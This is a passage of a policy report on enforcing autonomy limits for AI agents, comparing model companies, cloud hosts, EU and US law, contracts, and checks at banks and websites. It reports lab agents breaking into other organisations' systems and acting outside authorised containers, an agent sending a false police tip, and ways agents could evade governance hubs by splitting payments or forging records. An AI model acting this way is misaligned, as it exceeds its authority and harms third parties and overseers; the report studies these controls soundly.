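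A bill helps only if somebody checks it in time. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *Amazon's AI agents racked up huge bills while executives try to explain* that Amazon itself spent $1.8 million on Claude for a coding project and that nobody noticed for nearly five months.

Having one company act as both host and model provider doesn't necessarily help either. InfoQ's *AI Agents with Cloud Credentials Are Outrunning Billing Guardrails* (2026) describes a three-person agency that normally paid Amazon $10 to $15 a month and was charged $14,000 in a single day. Attackers had taken access keys from the agency's server, which Amazon hosted, and used them to run Claude on Bedrock, Amazon's model service.

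*One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill* (Churchill, 2026) describes an even faster accident, reported by Google Cloud and its security company Mandiant. An agent at a financial-services company found a corrupted entry in the accounts and kept trying to correct it. In under an hour it made more than 15,000 paid calls, which would take the shop's agent 75 days. The charges came to about $50,000, or roughly $3.30 a call.

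If the calls came at an even pace, a cap of 1,000 calls an hour would have stopped the agent within four minutes, at a cost of about $3,300. The same cap would not have stopped the police tip. Sudden rises in spending or traffic led to some of the quickest responses in these cases, while a harmful action that caused no unusual spending or traffic could go unnoticed for months.

### Which incidents become public

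These cases are far from a random sample. Anthropic describes the operations in its threat report as the most notable and novel it has found, not as typical misuse, and the report cannot include attackers Anthropic never caught. The report is good evidence that a model provider can catch some dangerous agents, but it does not show what share the provider catches.

Incidents inside AI companies come to light partly because someone decides to look, so a company that has reported none may not have searched its records. Anthropic began its search after a competitor's disclosure, and it found the January break-in while preparing records for an outside organisation. Outside researchers, not OpenAI, made the wiki activity public. A few days later, Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's agents had reached twelve more websites. An OpenAI spokesperson told Reuters that the wiki activity was unrelated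 to the Hugging Face breach and would not have belonged in a report about it, and that the company had disclosed relevant incidents in good faith.

Outsiders have had trouble finding out how common such incidents are. In August, US Congressman Greg Casar asked Anthropic how many times in the past year its internally deployed models had acted outside their authorised containers. In a second letter, on 2 September, Casar (2026) complained that the company had not answered that question or released its logs.

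Anthropic's first search found break-ins in about one run in 23,500, whereas AISI found unauthorised actions in about one run in 12. AISI gave its agents open internet access and difficult tasks, some of which it had set up wrongly, and it counted a wider range of actions. Neither rate measures how often a customer's agent does something harmful. AISI saw no clear indication of similar activity outside testing.

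Hosting companies have published much less. The accounting case is the closest to a report from a host, but Google also develops models and owns a security company, so it may have learned of the case in another role. Hosts may also have stopped agents without knowing it. A host that suspends a server over spam complaints has no need to find out whether an agent or an ordinary program wrote the messages, and its records will show only a spam complaint.

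Agents on open-weight models are probably missing from the public record for a different reason. When operators run the model on their own machines, no model company has a record of the calls, and a victim may recognise an attack without realising that an agent carried it out. Suppose that 100 harmful agents use closed models and another 100 run on their operators' own machines. Model companies catch 30 of the first group and publish ten cases, while nobody recognises any of the second group. The public record would then contain ten incidents, all caught by model companies, even though those companies caught only 15% of the harmful agents.

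## What obliges or encourages each of them to enforce limits?

None of the main EU and US rules on AI models or cloud hosting limits how long an agent may run without a person involved. EU law requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce the risks of autonomous use, but lets them choose how. The rules on hosting companies mostly concern who the customer is. Contracts come closer to limiting autonomy, because some model companies require a person to review certain decisions. Neither model companies nor hosts have much commercial reason to go further, although model companies have more to lose when an agent causes harm.

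### The EU AI Act and its Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, which can perform a wide range of tasks, and for the systems built on them. The strictest model rules apply to models with "systemic risk", a category meant for the most advanced ones. Providers of these models must test them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect them against theft.

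"Provider" here roughly means the company that develops a model and puts it on the market. Moonshot could therefore have these duties for its Kimi models, but an inference service that only runs them probably would not, even though it receives every request.

The Act has no separate category for agents. According to the European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, an agent normally contains a general-purpose model and also counts as an AI system, so the rules for both can apply. A model's autonomy or use of tools can determine whether it falls into the systemic-risk category, which carries stricter rules, but those rules do not cap autonomy.

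Providers can use the voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* to show that they meet their duties. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) chaired the groups that drafted it. A company that signs must write a framework explaining how it will decide whether a model's risks are acceptable. Before releasing a model, it identifies the risks, analyses each one and decides whether it can accept them. If it cannot, it adds safeguards and repeats the assessment. Every signatory must consider loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.

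The Code's safety chapter covers models, not systems, but signatories must consider the software that others will foreseeably build the model into. For agents, that includes the scaffold, so testing the model only as a chatbot would not be enough.

*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) found that the Code offers little guidance on handling these risks. The Code lists a lack of human oversight, and a model's ability to evade oversight, as sources of risk, but it does not discuss specific ways to control agents, such as oversight protocols or emergency stops at the model level. It mentions methods of identifying agents and monitoring incidents only as possible safeguards, and each company decides which measures are appropriate. A signatory could presumably comply either by interrupting long unattended runs or by training its model to behave well during them.

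Gardhouse and colleagues also think the Code's safeguards work better against a single harmful request than against an agent that gradually adopts a bad strategy. They counted 24 signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Meta had refused to sign.

The Code does give companies a reason to keep records. Samwald and colleagues warn that a company cannot rely on reconstructing a serious incident afterwards, because the information may by then be scattered, lost or overwritten. Signatories therefore need ways to track it in advance, which is harder when a customer has zero data retention.

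### A stop button for some systems

Article 14 of the Act requires the maker of a high-risk AI system to design it so that people can oversee it and halt it in a safe state. This requirement applies to systems, not models. High-risk uses include some in education, employment and the justice system. For an agent, the maker of the system is usually the maker of the scaffold. A model company has this duty if it sells the finished agent, but a company that only rents out the server does not.

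The online shop's refund agent would probably not count as high-risk, but general agent products might. Under draft guidelines that the Commission published in May 2026, a general-purpose system is high-risk unless its maker clearly excludes high-risk uses in its instructions, contracts and terms of service. A disclaimer alone is not enough. The EU has postponed the high-risk rules until December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system.

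Even then, Gardhouse and colleagues see two weaknesses. First, the maker must design the oversight measures and explain them, but the organisation using the system has no clear duty to carry out all of them. Second, some agents have no safe state to return to because they have already done something irreversible. For example, pressing "stop" will not recover $50 that the shop's agent has already sent to the wrong customer.

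### Enforcement in Brussels

The European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's duties on model providers since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, test a model, require a provider to reduce risks, and ask it to restrict, withdraw or recall the model, according to *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. It prefers to start with informal "technical compliance dialogues". The maximum fine is €15 million, or 3% of worldwide annual turnover for companies with a turnover above €500 million, as the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) explains.

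The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* reports that these powers cover any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever it is based, and that the Commission can fine a company just for refusing an information request. The Commission could presumably require a cap on unattended runs if it decided that a model's risk of loss of control was unacceptable, but it has not publicly proposed one.

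EU law can also affect companies that stand between an AI system and its users. Gardhouse and colleagues note that when authorities have to take a system off the market, they can in some circumstances ask online service providers or other third parties to restrict access to its API. A cloud company or router might receive such a request.

The first inquiries concern agents that the model companies ran themselves. In October 2026 the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information about the incidents in which their agents broke into other organisations' systems during tests. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reported that both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the Commission's AI Office considered them insufficient. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, said the office's requests covered security, external evaluation and how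 companies monitor the use of their models.

It is uncertain whether the Act applies to these incidents, because it exempts research and both companies were testing models when the break-ins happened. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised this doubt at the start. In early December, Bloomberg reported that formal investigations could open that month or slip to January. Its sources thought the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Commission confirmed only that it was assessing the companies' replies.

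If the Commission found the companies' monitoring inadequate, the companies might watch all long runs more closely, including those of customers. A decision against the companies would not by itself restrict customers' agents.

### Voluntary access and export controls in the United States

The US federal government has relied on both voluntary arrangements and export law. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) describes a June 2026 executive order that called for a voluntary framework under which companies would give the government access to their most capable models up to 30 days before release. The order said it did not create a licensing requirement. Yet the same month, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Lawfare calls the result a licensing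 system in practice.

Export controls restrict who may receive a technology. The June order barred foreign nationals from the two models whether or not they supervised their agents, but would have allowed an American to run either model unattended for a month.

The order's exact legal basis is unclear. A January 2025 rule made the weights of some AI models a category of controlled technology, but the Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. It formally removed the category in November 2026, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The June order therefore presumably rested on another part of export law.

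The withdrawal may influence companies more than the voluntary framework does. A developer that has seen a government remove a competitor's best model within hours has a strong reason to agree to official requests, even those with no legal force. If officials asked for limits on unattended agents, companies might adopt them without any law or public debate.

### Duties on hosting companies

Hosts already have some legal duties concerning what their customers do. Heim and colleagues mention laws on child sexual abuse material, personal data and terrorist content. These laws apply equally whether a person, an ordinary program or an agent is responsible. In the EU, the Digital Services Act also bars governments from imposing a general duty on hosts to monitor the information they store or to look for illegal activity. A law telling hosts to search their servers for unattended agents would be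 hard to reconcile with that ban.

Among proposals, an American customer-identification rule came closest to creating a new duty for scaffold hosts. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that US cloud companies verify the identities of their foreign customers, much as banks do, and report those who trained highly capable models. The proposal covered ordinary rented servers as well as AI chips, so it would have applied to the host of a $4 server. Heim and colleagues wanted to extend the checks to American customers who used enough computing power to train the most advanced models.

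The proposal does not appear to have become a final rule. In January 2025 President Trump revoked the executive order that called for the training reports, although the identity checks were also based on an earlier order from 2021. The rule would have required a host to know a foreign customer's name, but not whether the customer was running an agent.

Export controls on chips have advanced identity checks further. In January 2026 the Commerce Department set conditions for exporting Nvidia's H200 chips to China and Macau. According to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*, an exporter must describe how the buyer will keep prohibited users from reaching the chips remotely, and must list intended cloud customers in certain countries.

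A broader rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls for the Commerce Department, took effect on 19 November 2026. It is meant to stop companies from getting round restrictions on chip shipments by renting the same chips in a third country, according to the bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026).

The rule requires a licence to export or transfer advanced chips if the supplier knows that a data centre will use them to provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent company, in China or certain other countries. The requirement also applies if a data centre starts serving such customers later. Morrison Foerster adds that data centres already serving them have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence.

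"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, the government's measure of chip power, at one data centre or a group of linked ones. An H200 has a rating of about 15,800 units, so the threshold is roughly 760 chips, or 95 servers with eight chips each. A customer who rents two such servers to run Kimi K3.1 Pro for a few dozen agents would be at about 2% of the threshold.

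The rule gives GPU hosts a reason to record who owns their customers and how much computing power each one uses, which would help them enforce a limit on large fleets of agents. But an American company could run thousands of unsupervised agents on the chips without a licence, while a Chinese-owned company could need one even if its staff approved every tool call.

### What the contracts forbid

A company can restrict its customers by contract without waiting for a law. At the end of 2025, OpenAI's usage policies prohibited customers from automating high-stakes decisions in sensitive areas such as employment, housing, credit and medicine without human review. Anthropic had a similar list and, for consumer services, required a qualified professional to review advice or decisions in those areas before they became final.

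These terms limit what an agent may decide alone, but not how long it may run. The shop's agent could pay $30 refunds all month with nobody watching. A recruitment agent that rejected a single applicant without review would break OpenAI's policy, even if it ran for only a minute. However, neither company can reliably check whether a review took place outside the API.

Hosts' terms mainly protect other people and the host's own network. At the end of 2025, Amazon's acceptable use policy for its cloud prohibited illegal activity, attacks on other systems and unsolicited bulk email, among other things. Hetzner, a much smaller host, also prohibited cryptocurrency mining and scanning other people's networks. These rules applied equally to agents, people and ordinary programs. Neither policy required anyone to supervise the software on a server.

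Hetzner's ban on mining shows that a host can forbid a lawful use it does not want. A mining ban is much easier to enforce than a ban on scaffolds would be, though, because mining, unlike a scaffold, keeps a processor busy all day.

### What each company earns from a long run

A model company that charges by the token earns more the longer an agent runs. If the shop's agent missed 58 of its 200 calls each day while waiting overnight for the owner to confirm, Anthropic would lose up to $766 of the $2,640 it could earn from the agent in 30 days on Fable 5.2, or about $220 if the agent used caching. The loss would be smaller if the agent caught up in the morning. The server would cost $4 either way.

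Flat-rate subscriptions reverse this incentive, because a long run adds to the company's costs but not its revenue. This may explain why Anthropic has acted faster against heavy agent use on subscriptions than on its metered API.

Model companies have a stronger reason to act when an agent does harm. If an agent breaks into a company or sends the police a false tip, news reports name the model but rarely the company that rented out the server. The model's developer also risks fines, another forced withdrawal, and losing the trust of large customers. These risks encourage developers to act against agents that do visible damage, but give them much less reason to interrupt an agent that works quietly and unsupervised and pays its bills.

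A developer that was alone in introducing a strict autonomy limit would lose some customers to competitors. A law that applied to all developers would remove that disadvantage within its jurisdiction, so a developer might support such a law but decline to introduce a limit before its competitors do.

Scaffold hosts have little money at stake either way. If an investigator costs $40 an hour, six minutes of their time costs as much as a $4 server brings in each month. A host will therefore prefer automatic rules and respond mainly to complaints. It does have a good reason to stop spam and attacks, whether or not a person is supervising the program responsible, because other networks may block its addresses and cut off innocent customers.

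A GPU host can afford a proper check on a customer who pays at least $17,280 a month for an eight-chip server. But if it turns the customer away, it loses that revenue unless someone else is waiting for the chips.

Legal liability could make all these companies more careful. Kolt gives the example of a user who tells an agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website. He asks whether the agent may use any website, how often it must ask for consent, and who is liable if it causes harm. He argues that governing AI agents will require new technical and legal infrastructure to support liability.

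EU law does not yet create much pressure to enforce limits. Individuals cannot sue under the AI Act, although they can use other EU laws. Providers must report serious incidents when they can establish a causal link to their model or system, but Gardhouse and colleagues point out that the harm an agent causes may result from the model, outside tools and the operator's settings combined. If several companies each hold part of the evidence, each can plausibly blame another.

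### When the enforcer is also a competitor

Anthropic's and OpenAI's own agents compete with products that their API customers build. Either company could set an autonomy limit that favours its own agents, perhaps without intending to.

A rule that every long run needs verified human approval could favor Anthropic's own agent, even if it applied to every scaffold. Anthropic can verify approval inside a scaffold it wrote or a session it hosts, but with an independent scaffold it would have only the scaffold's report that somebody clicked "yes". If Anthropic accepted only its own records, a customer who wanted longer runs would have to buy Anthropic's agent. Anthropic's past restrictions on outside scaffolds have drawn a similar complaint.

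A fair rule would let independent scaffolds prove approval in a standard way and apply the same limits to a provider's own agents. Cloud companies need similar rules because several sell servers, models and agents together.

### The objection from private power

Critics can object that API enforcement gives a few companies too much power over lawful work. According to Menlo Ventures, Anthropic and OpenAI receive 86% of what American enterprises spend on models. If both applied the same autonomy rule, they would in effect decide how most of those enterprises could use agents. Each company would write the rule, decide who had broken it and impose the penalty. It could also ban innocent users by mistake, as Anthropic's filters did in January 2026.

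The same companies would have more reason to inspect customers' work. To determine whether a person is present, an automated system may have to read whole conversations, including a law firm's case notes or a journalist's correspondence with a source. A start-up building a coding agent has to send its prompts and tool descriptions to a company that sells a competing agent. Once a provider has built a system for finding certain kinds of use, a government can demand that the provider use it to find other kinds.

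Supporters of API enforcement can answer some of these concerns by proposing published rules. If the shop's owner knows that the agent will stop after 50 calls without confirmation, they can plan around that limit and tell whether the provider has applied it correctly. A ban on "excessive autonomy" would leave far more to the provider's judgement.

Who writes the rules also matters. More than a thousand people and organisations helped draft the EU's Code, and independent experts chaired the process. But Gardhouse and colleagues note that the AI Act gives model providers a leading role, and that critics complained that several American companies had privileged access.

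A right of appeal helps if the provider answers quickly. During a two-week appeal, the shop's agent would miss 2,800 calls. The provider could let an agent continue with frequent confirmations during the appeal, unless the agent seems to be attacking someone. The Digital Services Act requires hosts to give reasons when they suspend customers for illegal content or for breaking their terms, but it is not clear that a model API counts as hosting under that law.

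Outside auditors could check a random sample of suspensions. If they examined 400 and found 40 mistakes, they could estimate the error rate at 10%, give or take about three percentage points. They could also test whether the provider treated its own agents more leniently than others. The EU's Code envisages external evaluators, but their job is to assess a model's risks, so an audit of suspensions would need a separate mandate.

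Limits on data address the fear of surveillance most directly. A provider can enforce a cap of 50 calls between confirmations with only a counter for each account and the time of the last confirmation, without reading or storing any prompts. The more a rule depends on judging what an agent is doing or whether its operator is paying attention, the more text the provider has to examine. This is a good reason to prefer simple caps where they are adequate, even though they also interrupt people who supervise their agents well.

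Data limits conflict with appeals and audits, however. If the provider deletes the text, neither the customer nor an auditor can later show that a classifier misread it. The customer could instead keep the logs, as in the arrangement Anthropic is developing for large businesses, and submit the relevant part with an appeal. Small customers would need software to do this for them.

Three companies receive most cloud spending, so making hosts enforce the limits would still leave much of the power in a few private hands. But a wrongly suspended customer could recover more easily, because a server is far easier to replace than a closed model. If resellers also enforce a developer's ban, the customer can regain access to the model only by appealing.

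## Would it work better to check agents where they act?

Most of the harm people fear from agents happens when a bank moves money, a code repository accepts a change or a website publishes a message. Some researchers therefore want to check agents there instead of at the model company or the host. Such a check works the same way whether the agent uses Claude through an API or Kimi on its owner's chips. Chan and colleagues suggested that banks and other tool providers could refuse agents without an identifier, and under newer proposals they would also demand evidence about each action.

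### Evidence before an irreversible act

Salfeld-Nebgen (2026), in *Governing Actions, Not Agents*, starts from the way institutions control doctors, judges and financial officers. Nobody monitors a doctor's reasoning, but a prescription for a controlled drug needs a verified patient record, a check for dangerous interactions and a valid registration, each confirmed by a different source. Under the proposal, an agent may plan as it likes but holds no password or key for high-risk actions. It has to go through a program called a governance hub:

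1. The agent declares the action it wants to take. The hub returns a random identifier for this one request and a list of facts that others must confirm.
2. The agent collects a signed statement of each fact from an independent source. Each statement includes the identifier and an expiry time.
3. The hub checks the signatures, identifiers and expiry times, then applies a fixed rule to the facts. It refuses if a statement is missing or no rule permits the action.
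4. If the rule permits the action, the hub carries it out or gives the agent a narrow permission to do so. It records its decision in a log that nobody can alter unnoticed.

In one of the paper's examples, an agent tries to release new software. The hub allows this only if the tests pass and cover at least 80% of the code, two reviewers have approved it with no comments outstanding, and a security scan has found no serious flaws. Salfeld-Nebgen has built a prototype, but the paper gives only worked examples and reports no results from use.

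### One purchase by the shop's agent

Suppose the online shop's agent learns from customers' emails that blue cups have sold out, and wants to order 200 more for $900. The shop's payment company runs the hub. Its rule for orders above $500 requires three facts:

| Fact | Who confirms it |
|---|---|
| The shop has fewer than 20 blue cups left | The shop's stock system |
| The account receiving the money belongs to the supplier | The supplier's bank |
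| The owner approves this $900 order | The shop's bank, through an app on the owner's phone |

If the agent requests the payment at 1 a.m., the payment company refuses because the owner is asleep and can't approve it. The agent keeps answering email, whereas a compulsory confirmation at the model API could have stopped it until morning. When the owner approves the order, the agent fetches a new stock statement to replace the expired one, and the payment company pays the supplier.

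If the hub ran on the shop's own server, the owner could quickly delete the approval rule. The hub would then protect the owner from the agent, but it wouldn't protect anyone else from the owner. The payment company can enforce the rule because the money has to pass through it. Srinivasan (2026) notes in *AI Agents are Rewriting the Web’s Rules of Engagement* that PayPal, Google and Amazon have already launched protocols for agents to make purchases.

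The agent could still avoid the rule by placing two orders of $450. Salfeld-Nebgen acknowledges that the method does not stop an agent from dividing a harmful goal into steps that are each legitimate. A daily limit would help, but the payment company could count only the payments it handles. The hub also checks who signed a statement but not whether it is true. If the agent updates the shop's stock records as part of its job, it can produce the low stock figure it needs.

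Collecting evidence takes time and engineering work, so Salfeld-Nebgen recommends it for high-stakes actions but not routine ones. High-stakes actions may be fairly rare. In Anthropic's API study, only 0.8% of actions seemed irreversible. At that rate, an agent that makes 200 calls a day would take fewer than two irreversible actions. An agent that pays refunds would probably take more.

### Who gives an agent its authority?

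*Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* (Oswal and Cadeddu, 2026) argues that authority belongs to a deployment, a model put to work in a particular business, rather than to the model itself. One shop may use Claude only to answer questions, while another lets the same model pay refunds of up to $50. Anthropic can train the model to be careful in both shops, but it cannot know how much money each owner is willing to risk.

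In their system, the agent asks for permission before each action. A policy engine checks details such as the recipient and the amount, and refuses any action that nobody has defined. It also records the attempt so staff can decide whether to allow such actions in future. The system checks a stop switch at every request, so the switch takes effect at the agent's next action.

Oswal and Cadeddu, who build a commercial product of this kind, are open about its drawbacks. Every agent needs an extra program beside it, and the first one a company connects needs several times as much code as an uncontrolled agent. If the control system fails, every agent under it stops. One component that was supposed to verify records checked nothing for fifty days while reporting that it was ready. The system runs only in a few private pilots, so there are no measured results yet.

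Most of the system can't detect an agent that never contacts it, so the approach is useful to a company that wants to control its own agents, but not against an operator who doesn't want their agents controlled.

### A licence for computing power

*Resourced Authority* (Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme, 2026) proposes controlling an agent through its supply of computing power. The agent would run under a signed licence that names the model and sets a computing budget and an end date. When the budget is used up or the end date passes, the chip would stop until someone renews the licence.

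The people whom the agent affects would decide on each renewal by contributing units of a special currency for or against it. For each side, the mechanism adds the square roots of the contributions and squares the sum, which favours many small contributions over a single large one. Five supporters who give 4 units each score (5 × √4)² = 100, while one opponent who gives 36 units scores (√36)² = 36. The supporters win, despite giving only 20 units, if their score and their lead of 64 are above set minimums. A larger lead brings a larger budget, up to a ceiling based on separate safety evaluations.

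The AI chip enforces this licence by checking the signature and counting the computing. The chips belong to the model company or its cloud supplier if the model is closed, and to the GPU host if it is an open-weight model on rented chips. Neither the scaffold host nor the bank is involved. The licence could in principle reach operators who own their chips, which neither an API rule nor a hosting rule can do. But the hardware is still a prototype, and ordinary chips that people already own would presumably keep working without a licence.

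The chip is also the wrong place to measure a single small agent's usage, because an inference service shares its chips among many customers. The service would have to count each agent's usage separately, which amounts to a usage cap at the model API.

Chandra and colleagues point out that whoever holds the key for signing licences has the real authority. They consider their proposal a poor fit for personal assistants, which serve one person rather than a community, and they exclude catastrophic or irreversible harm from its scope. They have not solved the problem of an agent winning over the people who vote on it. A computing budget also can't be used to distinguish a $30 refund from a $30,000 theft.

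### Websites begin to refuse agents

In autumn 2026 some large websites began blocking agents altogether. Slashdot's *Websites Are Closing Their Doors to AI Agents* (2026) quotes a report by The Verge that sites were blocking agents from Meta, OpenAI, xAI and others. Yelp admitted only agents that paid for its data. Amazon blocked Muse, Meta's assistant, while Walmart, Gap and several other retailers agreed to let it shop. Shopify opened its network of online shops to agents.

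Some of the blocks may have been accidental. The Ukrainian news site InternetUA, in *Restrictions and bans* (2026), reports that Muse ran into Walmart's ordinary bot checks even though Walmart is a Meta partner. The Verge listed Delta Air Lines among the companies blocking agents, but Delta said only that it had no booking system for outside agents and did not confirm blocking any on purpose.

Banks restricted agents more deliberately. *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts* (Albu, 2026) reports that Citi bars outside agents from logging in or making transactions but lets customers share read-only account data with certain services. Bank of America wants a person to approve money leaving an account, which comes closest to restricting autonomy, since the other blocks apply to supervised and unsupervised agents alike.

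There is little evidence of harm at banks so far. *US banks have detected unvetted AI agents accessing customer bank accounts* (Hale, 2026) covered the discovery in October. *US banks are blocking third-party AI agents access to customer accounts* (Dunya News, 2026) cites an Axios report that some agents had tried to take actions their users did not appear to have requested. But Morgan Stanley had seen no such cases, according to a person familiar with the matter, and the head of Charles Schwab said the brokerage did not often have to block agents.

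Services also have commercial reasons to refuse agents. According to Albu, US lenders have told regulators that agents could move customers' idle deposits into products that pay more interest. Amazon has its own shopping agent, Buy for Me. If a rule left the decision entirely to each service, a service could exclude competitors in the name of safety, much as a model company could.

US law only partly supports websites that try to block agents. Amazon had won a court order against an agent in Comet, a browser made by the AI company Perplexity, but a federal appeals court overturned it on 4 August, according to Rijo's *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (2026). Comet runs on the user's computer and sends screenshots to Perplexity, which returns instructions. The court held that the user, not Perplexity, was therefore accessing Amazon's computers, so Amazon could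 not use the hacking laws against Perplexity. The court left that ruling in place in September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026), though the wider dispute continues.

Websites can still enforce their terms of service. *Amazon Blocked Meta's Muse, And Robots.txt Had Nothing To Say* (Manic, 2026) reports that Amazon relied on its terms against Muse. Robots.txt, the file in which a site lists unwanted automated visitors, did not help because Muse had no agent name to list. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) adds that AI companies face a greater legal risk if their agents do not connect through the user's own computer. Where an agent's software runs can therefore affect its maker's legal position, even when the agent makes the same purchase.

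### What an agent can prove about itself

A service has to tell agents apart before it can admit some and refuse others. Cloudflare's *Building an open Agentic Internet* describes two methods. Web Bot Auth lets an agent identify itself cryptographically, so a site doesn't have to trust a name that anyone could copy. With Private Access Control Tokens, a site that already knows a person, perhaps from past purchases, can vouch for them by issuing an anonymous token, which their agent can present at other sites.

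A cryptographic identity can show which registered agent sent a request, as long as nobody has stolen its key. It does not show whether the owner wanted this purchase or whether anyone is supervising the agent. Oswal and Cadeddu call a proven identity with no policy attached "a label". A token shows that a site trusts some person, but that person may not be watching the agent.

An agent can also avoid identifying itself. Dunya News reports that some customers have given agents their bank passwords, and that banks usually flag and block the resulting transactions but cannot treat them as unauthorised. An agent that uses the customer's own browser may be hard to distinguish from the customer.

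*Permission Manifests for Web Agents* (2026) proposes that each website publish a file stating what agents may do there. If many agents comply, as the paper predicts, websites could concentrate on detecting those that don't. Identification could similarly make it easier for websites to admit cooperative agents, but it would not expose uncooperative ones.

### Protection for those who take part

Checks at the point of action need thousands of services to take part, and many have not taken even simpler steps. Zyte's *State of Web Access 2026* (2026), a survey of 11,100 web pages by a company that sells web data, found that 58% of sites had no robots.txt file or had one that took no position on AI crawlers. Crawlers, which collect pages, are not the same as agents, but a robots.txt file is much easier to set up than a system for checking signed evidence. Banks can afford such a system, but the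 volunteer who spent six weeks deleting agents' messages from a German wiki probably could not.

On the other hand, gaps do less damage here than at the model API. A bank with no checks exposes only its own customers and the people they pay, while a model company that ignores a rule leaves its customers' agents able to act against any bank in the world. This advantage disappears when an attacker can use any target. For example, a spammer refused by 95 of 100 email services can use one of the five that don't check.

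An attacker who exploits a software flaw can avoid the check, because the attack never uses the hub. Strict evidence rules can also shut out people. The Philadelphia police might have stopped Claude's false murder tip by requiring proof of identity, but they would also have lost tips from witnesses who were afraid to give their names.

Each service sees only what happens on its own systems. The espionage group in Changsha targeted about fifty organisations, and each could at best have noticed the attack on itself. Anthropic could connect the attacks because the group used its models. A model company has this wider view but often cannot tell real actions from tests. A bank knows for certain that a payment went through, but not that the same agent has made 49 similar payments elsewhere. A host can cover every program on a server but usually knows little about what those programs do.

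The restrictions described at the start of this report therefore suit different places:

| Restriction | Most suitable place | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Caps on turns, usage or running time | The company running the model, or the GPU host for large fleets | It can count calls or chips, while a bank sees only occasional actions |
| Approval before certain actions | The bank, repository or website that carries out the action | It can withhold the action itself, whichever model the agent uses |
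| Identification | The service receiving the request, with help from model companies and hosts | The service can demand an identifier, and the others may know who the operator is |
| Vetted access | The model company for dangerous abilities, and each service for its own accounts | Each can refuse what it supplies |
| A ban on fully autonomous agents | None of them alone | None can observe all human supervision, though a bank can require a person's approval for its own payments |
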